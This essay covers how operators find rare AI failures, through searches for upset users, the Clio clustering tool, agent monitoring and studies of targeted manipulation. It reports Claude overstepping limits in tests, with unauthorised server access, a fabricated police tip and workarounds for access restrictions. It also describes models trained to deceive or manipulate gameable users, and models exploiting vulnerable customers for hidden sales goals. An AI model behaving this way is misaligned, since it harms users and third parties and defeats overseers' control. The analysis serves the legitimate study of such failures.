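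Meta had told its Oversight Board by September 2023 that it had a working Hebrew classifier. According to the Middle East Institute, Meta admitted internally soon after October 7 that it was not using the classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data. Meta (2025) reports that since November 2024 the company has sent Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. Meta decided to take no further action on BSR's recommendation to track hate speech by the group it targets, citing limited resources and other priorities.

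## Finding failures that nobody has defined yet

An operator can count a failure only after somebody has described it, and people usually describe a new failure some time after it has begun. Meta's inability to track antisemitic posts is one example of this problem. Another is calculator hacking, which reached ChatGPT's users before OpenAI had a category for it. To find such failures in live use, an operator needs a search that doesn't start from a list of known failures.

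### Starting from the user's reaction

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches for failures in ChatGPT that nobody has defined yet. The search is based on the idea that people react when an assistant fails them, even if they don't know what went wrong.

The company first uses reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, to find past conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. The models read only conversations from users whose settings allow it. People also become upset for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, so the models next judge whether the assistant did something wrong that could explain the change. They describe any problem they find and quote evidence for it. Finally, models group the problems and summarise each group, so that recurring faults can be told apart from one-off mistakes.

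In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, without making clear whether to remove a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking first or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and complained that all their data was gone. Sheahan notes that the mistake would have been hard to detect without that complaint. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue, when it could have taken the obvious next step. A grader that read one reply at a time would have found little wrong with them.

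Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Searching these conversations is more efficient than reading at random, but it misses most violations. If the mood worsens in 5% of conversations, for instance, those conversations contain only about 10% of all violations.

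Low recall matters less here than when measuring a rate, because a few dozen similar cases are enough to recognise a new kind of failure. The invented assistant's rare tool fails 1,000 times a week. If 10% of those failures visibly upset the user, the search has 100 cases a week to group. Once somebody has named the fault, the operator can define it and estimate its rate from a proper sample. The share of upset users who met the fault would be a poor estimate of that rate, because the search selected those users for being upset.

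Sheahan also tested the judges on a mixture of real conversations and ones in which human testers had tried to provoke failures. The judges scored each problem's severity from 0 to 7. Among three OpenAI models, GPT-5's scores were closest to those of human experts, followed by those of the older o3 and then the still older o1. The models ranked in the same order on F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Sheahan concludes that o1, released about a year earlier, was not capable enough for this kind of audit. However, failures were more common in the test set than in ordinary traffic, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the judges' flags in live use.

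As a further check, the judges compared versions of ChatGPT without being told what to expect. They found GPT-5 less colloquial than GPT-4o and less likely to make untrue statements, which matched the release notes and social media posts. This is good evidence that the judges detect real differences, but weaker evidence that they find failures nobody has noticed, because users had already noticed these differences.

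### Harm that users don't react to

OpenAI found one case by luck. A user had asked ChatGPT to rewrite a message pleading with someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The search picked up the conversation only because a model attributed the distress in the message to the user, so it would probably have missed a scam message with a cheerful tone.

The same gap covers people who are pleased with responses that harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that an assistant will distort a user's beliefs, take over their moral judgments or make their personal decisions for them. It found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At least a moderate risk of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations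 on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of all the conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up than average. Some users had come to believe in conspiracies that Claude had confirmed, and so had sent confrontational messages or ended relationships. Most of them still expressed belief in the conspiracies and expressed no regret. A search for worsening moods would tend to miss these conversations, and a satisfaction score would count many of them as successes.

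The ratings come from people who volunteer feedback, and they may not be typical. A conversation that risks distorting a user's beliefs also may not harm the user. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. They regard this as a lower bound, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

But they defined the harms they were looking for in advance, so their study doesn't show how to find unnamed ones. One way to do this without definitions or a reaction from the user is to look for places where two detectors disagree. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used a tool of the same name to sort Claude conversations by topic. A model rated how concerning each conversation seemed, and the team compared each topic's average rating with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had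 flagged its conversations.

The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but their disagreements revealed failures in the classifiers. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged harmless conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Nobody had set out to test either topic. The comparison can't reveal a failure that both measures miss.

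### What a count of zero shows

An operator can also have a model watch every task as it happens. OpenAI does this for the coding agents its own staff use, and in March 2026 it released some results. According to IT Brief UK, the company had monitored tens of millions of tasks over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many because staff were testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as a model consistently working towards a hidden aim (coherent scheming).

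How reassuring that zero is depends on the monitor's recall. If N serious cases occurred and the monitor catches each with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that it raised no alert at all is

(1 − r)^N.

The table gives the largest number of cases for which that chance is still at least 5%.

| Monitor's recall | Serious cases that could have gone unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
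| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

The formula does not include the number of tasks. If OpenAI had watched ten times as many tasks and still seen no alert, the highest plausible *rate* of serious cases would be ten times lower, but the number that could have gone undetected would be the same. The number matters more than the rate when a single case could do great damage.

Nobody can measure a monitor's recall on real scheming before anyone has found a real case. Staff can test the monitor on imitated cases or replay known incidents, as OpenAI did after its long-running model got around restrictions. But the monitor may do better on these than on unfamiliar cases. The formula also assumes that the monitor misses cases independently. If the monitor can't detect one kind of scheming, it will miss every case of that kind, and the table does not apply.

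OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported on their own, along with others they had not. This is useful evidence, but its strength depends on the number of reports. If there were 30, the monitor's miss rate for such cases could still be as high as 10%, by the rule of three. Employees can also report only what they notice, and an agent that hid its actions well enough to fool its user might also evade the monitor.

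A detector also misses failures in records it never reads. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The tests were meant to be simulations without internet access, but a faulty configuration had connected them to the internet. The AI agent that Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts had overlooked some of them. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while preparing records for METR, which evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January.

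Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is much better evidence than the July search, but a method that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search.

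### Complaints that seem to contradict each other

User complaints can also reveal failures that nobody has defined, but users report only a small fraction of failures, as Bejar's figures for Instagram showed. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collected 36 public failures of AI systems and classed 53% of them as silent, meaning that people discovered them weeks or months later through a complaint, an audit or a manual review. The sample is small, and its bias is hard to judge because it leaves out failures that nobody has discovered and probably many that automatic monitoring caught before they became public.

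Complaints are most useful when they agree. Those about Claude Code in the spring of 2026 were inconsistent, and Anthropic eventually traced them to three changes, including the memory bug and the instruction to keep text short.

| Change | In force | Where it applied | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Users who kept the default setting | Claude seemed less intelligent |
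| Memory bug | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to keep text short | April 16 to April 20 | All users | Worse code |

On April 1, a programmer who had kept the default setting and taken a long break would have run into two of these problems, while one who had raised the setting and worked without a break would have run into neither. From April 10 to April 16, none of the three problems was active, at least for people with the current version.

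The memory bug also prevented Claude Code from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Their complaints would have looked like a billing problem. Anyone who read all the complaints together could reasonably have concluded that users disagreed about Claude, and Anthropic said it had trouble at first distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It gave much of the credit for finding the faults to people who used the program's feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

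An operator can make vague complaints more useful by recording the tool, settings, version and length of any pause with each one. Suppose users of the invented assistant complain about 1% of failures and also, for unrelated reasons, after one conversation in 10,000. The operator receives about 1,020 complaints a week, ten of which are about failures of the rare tool. If the tool worked, there would be about 1,010, but nobody would notice the difference because the total varies by about 30 by chance. Among conversations that used the tool, there would be 12 complaints instead of two, an increase that chance would almost never produce.

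Some groups complain more readily than others, so a low complaint rate from one language or age group doesn't prove that the assistant serves it well. Comparing each group's complaint rate with its own past rate partly avoids this problem, but it won't reveal a fault that has been there since the group began using the product.

### The false police tip

Complaints don't help find a failure when the people affected don't know about it. On July 18, 2026, during an Anthropic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, but it had invented the sighting, and the page contained no description of a suspect.

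Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which told Claude to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anthropic had barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and sending anything destructive, but "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Sending a false tip was not clearly among the expected harms that Anthropic had listed.

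The police website marked the tip as spam, so no investigator saw it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police learned of it when Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

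The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026. Besides submitting sensitive forms, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the known effects as minimal and said most cases involved "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

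The discovery of the tip and Anthropic's announcement that its search of 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins came 19 days apart. The two findings are compatible, since Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the break-ins. But finding nothing in a search for one kind of incident is weak evidence that other kinds are absent. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

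### When privacy rules remove the smallest groups

All these searches involve reading conversations that may contain medical, financial or business secrets. Clio reduces the need for people to read them. A model summarises each conversation without private details, and Clio groups similar summaries into clusters. It then discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Another model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, and a final check removes any clusters that still reveal private information.

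Clusters have a minimum size because a description of a very small cluster is close to a description of the people in it. Removing names may not protect someone who is the only person in a town with a particular illness and job. Tamkin and colleagues also protect small groups, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. They found formal privacy guarantees difficult to apply to free text, so they combine several imperfect safeguards.

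The same rule removes the groups where a concentrated failure is hardest to see. Suppose an operator runs a tool like Clio on 100,000 of the invented assistant's conversations, with a minimum cluster size of 50. About 200 conversations would use the rare tool, and ten of those would go wrong. Those ten are too few to form a visible cluster, so they would either disappear or end up in a larger cluster with conversations that went well.

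The simplest remedy is a bigger sample. A million conversations would include about 100 of the tool's failures and cost roughly $490 to process, based on Tamkin and colleagues' 2024 estimate of about $49 per 100,000 conversations. A bigger sample doesn't help if all the failures come from one account, because the requirement for a minimum number of accounts would still exclude them.

The operator can also select the traffic before grouping it. The tool's 20,000 weekly conversations contain 1,000 failures, more than enough to form a cluster without changing the minimum size. Anthropic used this approach in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. It ran Clio on a sample of conversations in which Claude had used a computer, to look for unanticipated risks. This approach works only if somebody already suspects the feature.

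Anthropic makes a larger exception for safety investigations. It drops the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and it allows the results to be traced to individual accounts, but only a small number of authorised staff can see them. This seems a sensible compromise for serious misuse, although users have to trust the company's access controls. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio finds patterns across many conversations and is not useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse.

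Minimum sizes don't guarantee privacy either. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that an attacker who plants conversations can sometimes get past its safeguards. Their concern became more pressing in August 2026, when Anthropic began a pilot that lets outside researchers use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude. An outside audit for the pilot failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that it did not consider attackers who can plant conversations.

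They favour formal guarantees, which some similar systems already provide. The best-known, differential privacy, typically adds random noise so that the results barely depend on any one person's data. The noise hardly affects a count of 10,000 but can swamp a count of ten, so stronger privacy of this kind would also hide small groups.

People can also choose to give up some privacy when something goes wrong by sending the whole conversation with their complaint. For everyone else, an operator could record the total number of conversations in clusters below the minimum size and their average severity, as rated by a model. If these figures covered enough small clusters, they would reveal very little about any one person, and a sudden rise in severity would give authorised staff a reason to look more closely.

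## Misbehaviour that affects only a small share of users

Most of the concentrated failures described so far came from bugs, gaps in testing or neglect of a small language group. Training can also cause such failures even when everything works as intended. If a developer trains a model to earn good ratings, and a few users rate harmful answers highly, the model can learn to harm those users while treating everyone else well.

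### Training on ratings from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training and mostly behaved well, and trained it on the users' ratings in four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
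|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, gambling or violence | Encourage it |
| Booking | A user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | A user asks a question that reveals their political views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

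Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations. A second language model played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, each weighted by the probability the second model assigned to it.

In each round, the team collected new conversations and ranked them by reward. The top sixteenth served as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, in place of real thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The team then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad. Many other methods need two answers to the same question, which companies rarely get from users. The team trained until the average reward stopped rising, then evaluated the version with the highest reward because a developer would probably choose that one.

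At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful tactics could win positive feedback from them. The model began behaving harmfully within a few rounds. The team then made the therapy setting more realistic by mixing in users who rewarded sound advice. The model could see a short "memory" of each user's background and character, which suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to pick them out and encourage their harmful behaviour, while behaving normally with the rest.

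The team showed the difference with two versions of a restaurant owner, Mateo, who shouted at his staff and wife and wanted to stop. When the memory about Mateo described him as receptive to feedback, the model offered to help him explore the causes of his anger. When it described him as someone who believed the chatbot was infallible, the model told him to yell at his staff and family more often.

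Words like "gullible" may have made gameable users too easy to recognise, so the team tried other clues, this time with half the users gameable. In one version, the memories differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than in the original version.

The paper shows the harm rates for the 2% population only in a graph, but it gives figures for two harder versions in which half of the users were gameable. The opening messages differed subtly in one version and were identical in the other, where the model had to tell users apart by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

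### Why the average rating rises

In a hypothetical example, ordinary users rate good answers 8 and harmful ones 2, while gameable users rate good answers 3 and harmful ones 9.

| What the model does | Ordinary users (98%) | Gameable users (2%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone good answers | 8 | 3 | 7.90 |
| Gives everyone harmful answers | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Gives harmful answers only to gameable users | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

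If g is the share of gameable users, and they rate a harmful answer d points higher than a good one, perfect targeting raises the average by

g × d.

This is above zero no matter how small the group is. Here it is 0.12 points, or about 1.5%, and a developer who watched only the average would see a slightly better model.

Training can pick up such a small gain because it works on individual conversations. Selecting the most extreme conversations may also give a small group of users more influence. If the developer ranked all conversations together and every conversation with a gameable user landed in the top sixteenth, 2% of the conversations would supply 32% of the good examples.

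Targeting is harder when the model can't be sure who is gameable. Let q be the probability that a particular user is. In the example, a harmful answer gains 6 points with a gameable user and loses 6 with an ordinary one, so it pays only if

6q > 6(1 − q),

which means that q must be above 50%. If half of all users are gameable, any clue in that direction is enough. If only 2% are, the clue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the others. A clue found in 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others would raise the probability from 2% to only about 7%.

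The experiments with subtle clues therefore may not carry over to a population with few gameable users. Williams and colleagues also expected their 75% and 20% figures to change with the share of gameable users. However, a real chatbot that remembers months of conversation might have much better clues. Training on ratings from paid reviewers carries less of this risk, because the model usually has no information about the reviewer and can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

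### What tests and vetoes missed

The team ran the trained models on two standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, and one for toxic language. The first sycophancy test measures how much a user's stated opinion changes the accuracy of the model's answers to quiz questions. The second measures how much the user's attitude to a poem, argument or solution changes the model's feedback on it. Higher scores are worse on all three tests.

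| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original. Nothing in the test questions suggested a gameable user, so they did not trigger its misbehaviour.

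Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data greatly improved the scores but did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the data. A developer who relied on the scores would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

A test made of pairs like the two Mateos could reveal the targeting, but only if testers varied the right trait, and few would think to try favourite colours. Reading a random sample of the therapy conversations would be more reliable, since about 2% of them would be harmful. In a general-purpose product, though, therapy conversations might be a small part of the traffic. If they made up 1% of the invented assistant's conversations, and 2% of them came from gameable users, the model would behave harmfully in 2,000 conversations a week. That would double the assistant's failures, but only raise its overall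 failure rate from 0.02% to 0.04%.

The team also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before they entered the training data. They tried four versions of the veto: a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the vetoed answers as bad examples. Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

In the therapy and politics settings, the judge recognised much of the harmful behaviour, but the model still learned it from borderline answers that passed the veto. If users prefer a mildly indulgent answer to a firm one and both pass, training pushes the model towards indulgence. The same judge would probably do more good if it checked answers before users saw them, because it could then block the extreme answers too.

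In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead. It told one user that reading subtitles at a film festival could be tiring and suggested watching a trailer first. According to the 2024 version of the paper by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, the judge could see the failed tool calls and had explicit instructions that hiding errors from the user was deceptive, but it still struggled to recognise this subtler tactic.

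Reading the model's reasoning might not have helped much either. In the same version, the written reasoning of a model trained with 10% gameable users almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. A monitor that searched for openly stated bad intentions would have missed most of this advice.

### How much this says about real users

The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but not how often it does so in practice. The simulated users were more consistent than real people, and every conversation received a rating. The booking tool failed every time. In the advice setting, harmful choices always led to good experiences, at least in the short term. The conversations had only one or two rounds. The models were small, although the team found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

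A later paper, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), uses versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings. It finds that safety training can lessen or worsen harmful behaviour, depending on how the setting is designed.

There is less evidence from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model partly on the "Love" reactions that people gave its chatbot's answers. A reward model learned to predict which answers would get a Love reaction, and Meta combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version that gave the most weight to the Love score received 28% more Love reactions than the version that gave it no weight.

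The model's scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and its tone became more "bubbly". When the training pushed too hard for Love, models repeatedly ended their answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model also sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing.

Han and colleagues did not look for harm to vulnerable users, so their study neither confirms nor contradicts the simulations, but it shows how few people could account for an improvement. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a Love reaction, so a 28% increase is fewer than three extra reactions per 10,000 messages. The reactions also clustered in certain kinds of conversation, including emotional bonding with the AI.

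Williams and colleagues noticed that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm involved companies that are among the few known to train on user feedback. This fits their results but is weak evidence, because there are few such cases and companion apps probably attract more lonely or distressed people to begin with.

### When an operator sets the goal

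A model can also target vulnerable people because of an instruction from the business that deploys it. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as customer service assistants in 540 everyday situations. In one, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When it had hidden instructions to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

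For each situation, the team found which option a model preferred and then made the other one its goal. The team wrote customers' messages in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". This let it distinguish a model that targeted vulnerable customers from one that had become pushier with all customers.

Fourteen of the 15 models pursued the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or financial strain to do so. Across the nine open models, an explicit goal raised the share of replies that exploited the customer's situation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for their matched controls, and by 6.7 points more for distressed customers than for theirs. But the models exploited customers who lacked knowledge less than knowledgeable ones, and having nobody to ask made no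 clear difference, so "vulnerable" was too broad a category. The behaviour isn't inevitable, since the one exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the goal in no more than 2.1% of its replies.

The team's best detectors identified exploitative replies with 79% accuracy, compared with an average of at most 62% for general-purpose models acting as judges. However, half of the replies in the test sets were exploitative. If only 1% were, and the detector remained 79% accurate on both exploitative and non-exploitative replies, fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct. The detectors also did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

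### How many people are vulnerable, and how often the model fails them

OpenAI's estimates, published in October 2025, are the most detailed public figures on vulnerable chatbot users. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users for that year, which lets us roughly estimate the number of people in each category.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
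|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Approximate number of people | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Hard-test score, previous GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Hard-test score, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in failures on the hard test | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Estimated fall in failures in live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. The numbers also refer to signs in conversations, not diagnoses. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, about 400,000 of the 560,000 people would be false alarms. Missed cases, on the other hand, would lower the estimate.

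A vulnerable group's size and the failure rate within it are separate quantities. The number of people the model fails in a week is

N × v × f,

where N is the number of users, v is the share who are vulnerable and f is the share of those people who receive at least one bad answer. If more people start telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, v rises even if the answers are as good as before. If an update makes the answers worse, f rises and v may not change at all.

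OpenAI published estimates of v but not of f, only of how much the failure rate per response had fallen. A 65% fall could be from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 560,000 people had one relevant exchange in a week, the number who received a bad answer would fall from 112,000 to about 39,000 in the first case and from 5,600 to about 2,000 in the second.

The number of people affected may also fall by less than the failure rate per response. For example, if each person sends ten relevant messages and failures are independent, cutting the failure rate from 20% to 7% lowers the share of people who get at least one bad answer from 89% to 52%. A 65% drop in the failure rate reduces the number of people affected by only about 42%.

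### Why OpenAI used deliberately hard tests

Only one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, so random sampling is a slow way to measure how well a model answers these messages. Telling a 20% failure rate from a 7% one takes about 105 of them for each version of the model, which means drawing about a million messages at random. OpenAI also wanted to test the model before release, when there was no traffic to sample.

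OpenAI wrote difficult tests and scored each answer on several safety conditions. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the tests came from cases that existing models were not yet handling well. A model that failed in only 1% of real conversations could still score very low on a test built from cases like those failures, so the previous GPT-5's score of 27% on the mental health test doesn't mean that it gave bad answers to 73% of people with signs of psychosis or mania.

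The size of the improvement can also differ between a test and live traffic. On the mental health test, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, while the estimated reduction in live traffic was 65%. For suicide and self-harm, the two reductions were nearly the same. A test built from an old model's mistakes contains few cases that the old model handled well, so it could miss new mistakes in those cases.

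Clinicians also compared the updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on hard conversations. They found that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired answers on mental health, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. These reductions are smaller than most of those in the automated tests, but the comparison is with a different model.

The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. How good this is depends on how often they approved of the answers, because chance alone would produce 50% agreement if each clinician approved of half the answers and 68% if each approved of 80%. A score of 92% reflects an automated grader's judgement of whether the answers followed OpenAI's guidelines, and a clinician might well disagree about some of them. More test cases would not settle disagreements over what counts as a failure.

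Some failures become visible only over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short, temporary notes about earlier signs of serious risk. In OpenAI's hard multi-conversation tests, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates or new estimates of how many users are at risk. The notes are meant to protect people, but whether such a memory helps or harms vulnerable users depends partly on what the model has learned to do with it. Williams's model used similar information to select which users to manipulate.

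### Vulnerable users of Claude

Sharma and colleagues measured the vulnerability of Claude's users separately from the risk of disempowerment. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. At 100 million conversations a day, the measured rates would mean roughly 300,000 such conversations, and 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

Dividing the second number by the first gives about 25%, which is the highest possible rate at which Claude puts severely vulnerable people's beliefs at severe risk. The rate would be that high only if every high-risk conversation involved a severely vulnerable user. The study found that the risk generally increased with the user's vulnerability, but it doesn't show which caused which, and the same model rated both.

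Those ratings are also approximate. Claude Opus 4.5 placed more than 95% of test conversations within one level of a human rating, but the scale had only four levels. Confusing "moderate" with "severe" could noticeably change a figure as small as 0.076%.

The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose, especially around June 2025. It also rose within the highest-risk topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain the whole increase. But signs of vulnerability became more common too. More vulnerable people may have started rating conversations, or people may have become more willing to discuss their problems. The researchers could not determine how much of the increase came from changes in users and how much from changes in Claude.

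The extra thumbs-up that users gave these risky conversations are the kind of feedback that led to targeting in the simulations. To see whether such feedback might influence Claude's training, the team tested a preference model, which scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model picked the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, and its choices did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers. This is mildly reassuring, but the result is an average over all the prompts, so it could be the same even if the model favoured such answers for some users and avoided them for others.

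## Harm done in many small amounts

In most of the cases so far, a reviewer who opened the right conversation could see that something had gone wrong. Harm can also come in amounts so small that each one looks acceptable or isn't worth the effort of checking.

If each use of such a low-capacity channel carries an amount a, then n uses carry

n × a.

A limit on single uses restricts the amount per use but not the number of uses, so the total can keep growing. Some exploits work only because each use is small, since a larger one would make the victim or the bank look more closely.

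Suppose the invented assistant's rare tool can issue refunds of up to $20 without a person's approval, and each of its 1,000 weekly failures wrongly refunds $15. No refund exceeds the limit, but the operator loses $15,000 a week, or $780,000 a year. If the tool's justified refunds come to about $30,000 a week, the fault raises the weekly total by half. Tracking that total would probably reveal the fault, which checking each refund against the limit would miss.

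### FTC v. API Trade

In March 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked a federal court in Illinois to stop a scheme that had run since at least 2006. *Federal Trade Commission's Memorandum in Support of Its Ex Parte Motion* (2010) alleges that unknown people, probably outside the US, charged more than 1.3 million credit and debit cards without the owners' permission. The charges ranged from 20 cents to $10, and most cards were charged only once. The charges totalled more than $10 million.

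The organisers used spam emails to recruit at least 14 "money mules" in the US, who thought they were applying to work for an international finance company. The FTC did not know whether the mules realised they were taking part in a fraud. The mules formed 16 companies, including API Trade, and opened bank accounts in the companies' names. The organisers invented more than 100 merchants, each with a website, an address, a phone number and an "owner" whose identity they had stolen. Card processors, the firms that handle card payments for shops, gave these merchants accounts. The money went from the cards through the fake merchants to the 16 companies, and the mules wired it to six countries, including Estonia, Cyprus and Kyrgyzstan.

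A cardholder would find a small charge under a name such as "Adele Services", with a toll-free number beside it. People who called reached a disconnected line or a recording, and nobody returned their calls. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010) says the vast majority of victims didn't notice the charge, misunderstood it or never formally disputed it.

Press reports give slightly different totals of 1.35 million cards and $9.5 million. Computerwoche's *FTC says scammers stole millions using virtual companies* reports that victims noticed only 78,724 of the charges. Charette's *Stealing Millions 25 Cents at a Time* reports the same number as disputed charges, which is probably the safer reading, because a person can notice a 25-cent charge and not dispute it. On either reading, about 94% went uncontested. The FTC had received just over 1,000 complaints,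 or roughly one for every 1,300 cards.

Checks on individual cards could detect very little, because each card typically showed one small payment to a plausible shop, with no second payment to compare it with. According to Charette, most fraud detection systems also ignored charges under $10. The pattern appears only when the charges are counted by something other than the card. The averages below use the press totals, and the number of bank accounts is the sum of those the FTC lists for each company.

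| Unit of count | Number | Average charges | Average amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 1.35 million | 1 | $7 |
| Bank account | at least 323 | about 4,200 | $29,000 |
| Merchant | about 100 | about 13,500 | $95,000 |
| Company that received the money | 16 | about 84,000 | $590,000 |

Disputes were also too scattered for most banks to see a pattern. A bank that had issued 1% of the cards would have received about four disputes a week over the four years, spread across some 100 merchant names. A processor that counted disputes by merchant would have seen the pattern more easily, because the average fake merchant had nearly 800 disputes, or about 6% of its charges.

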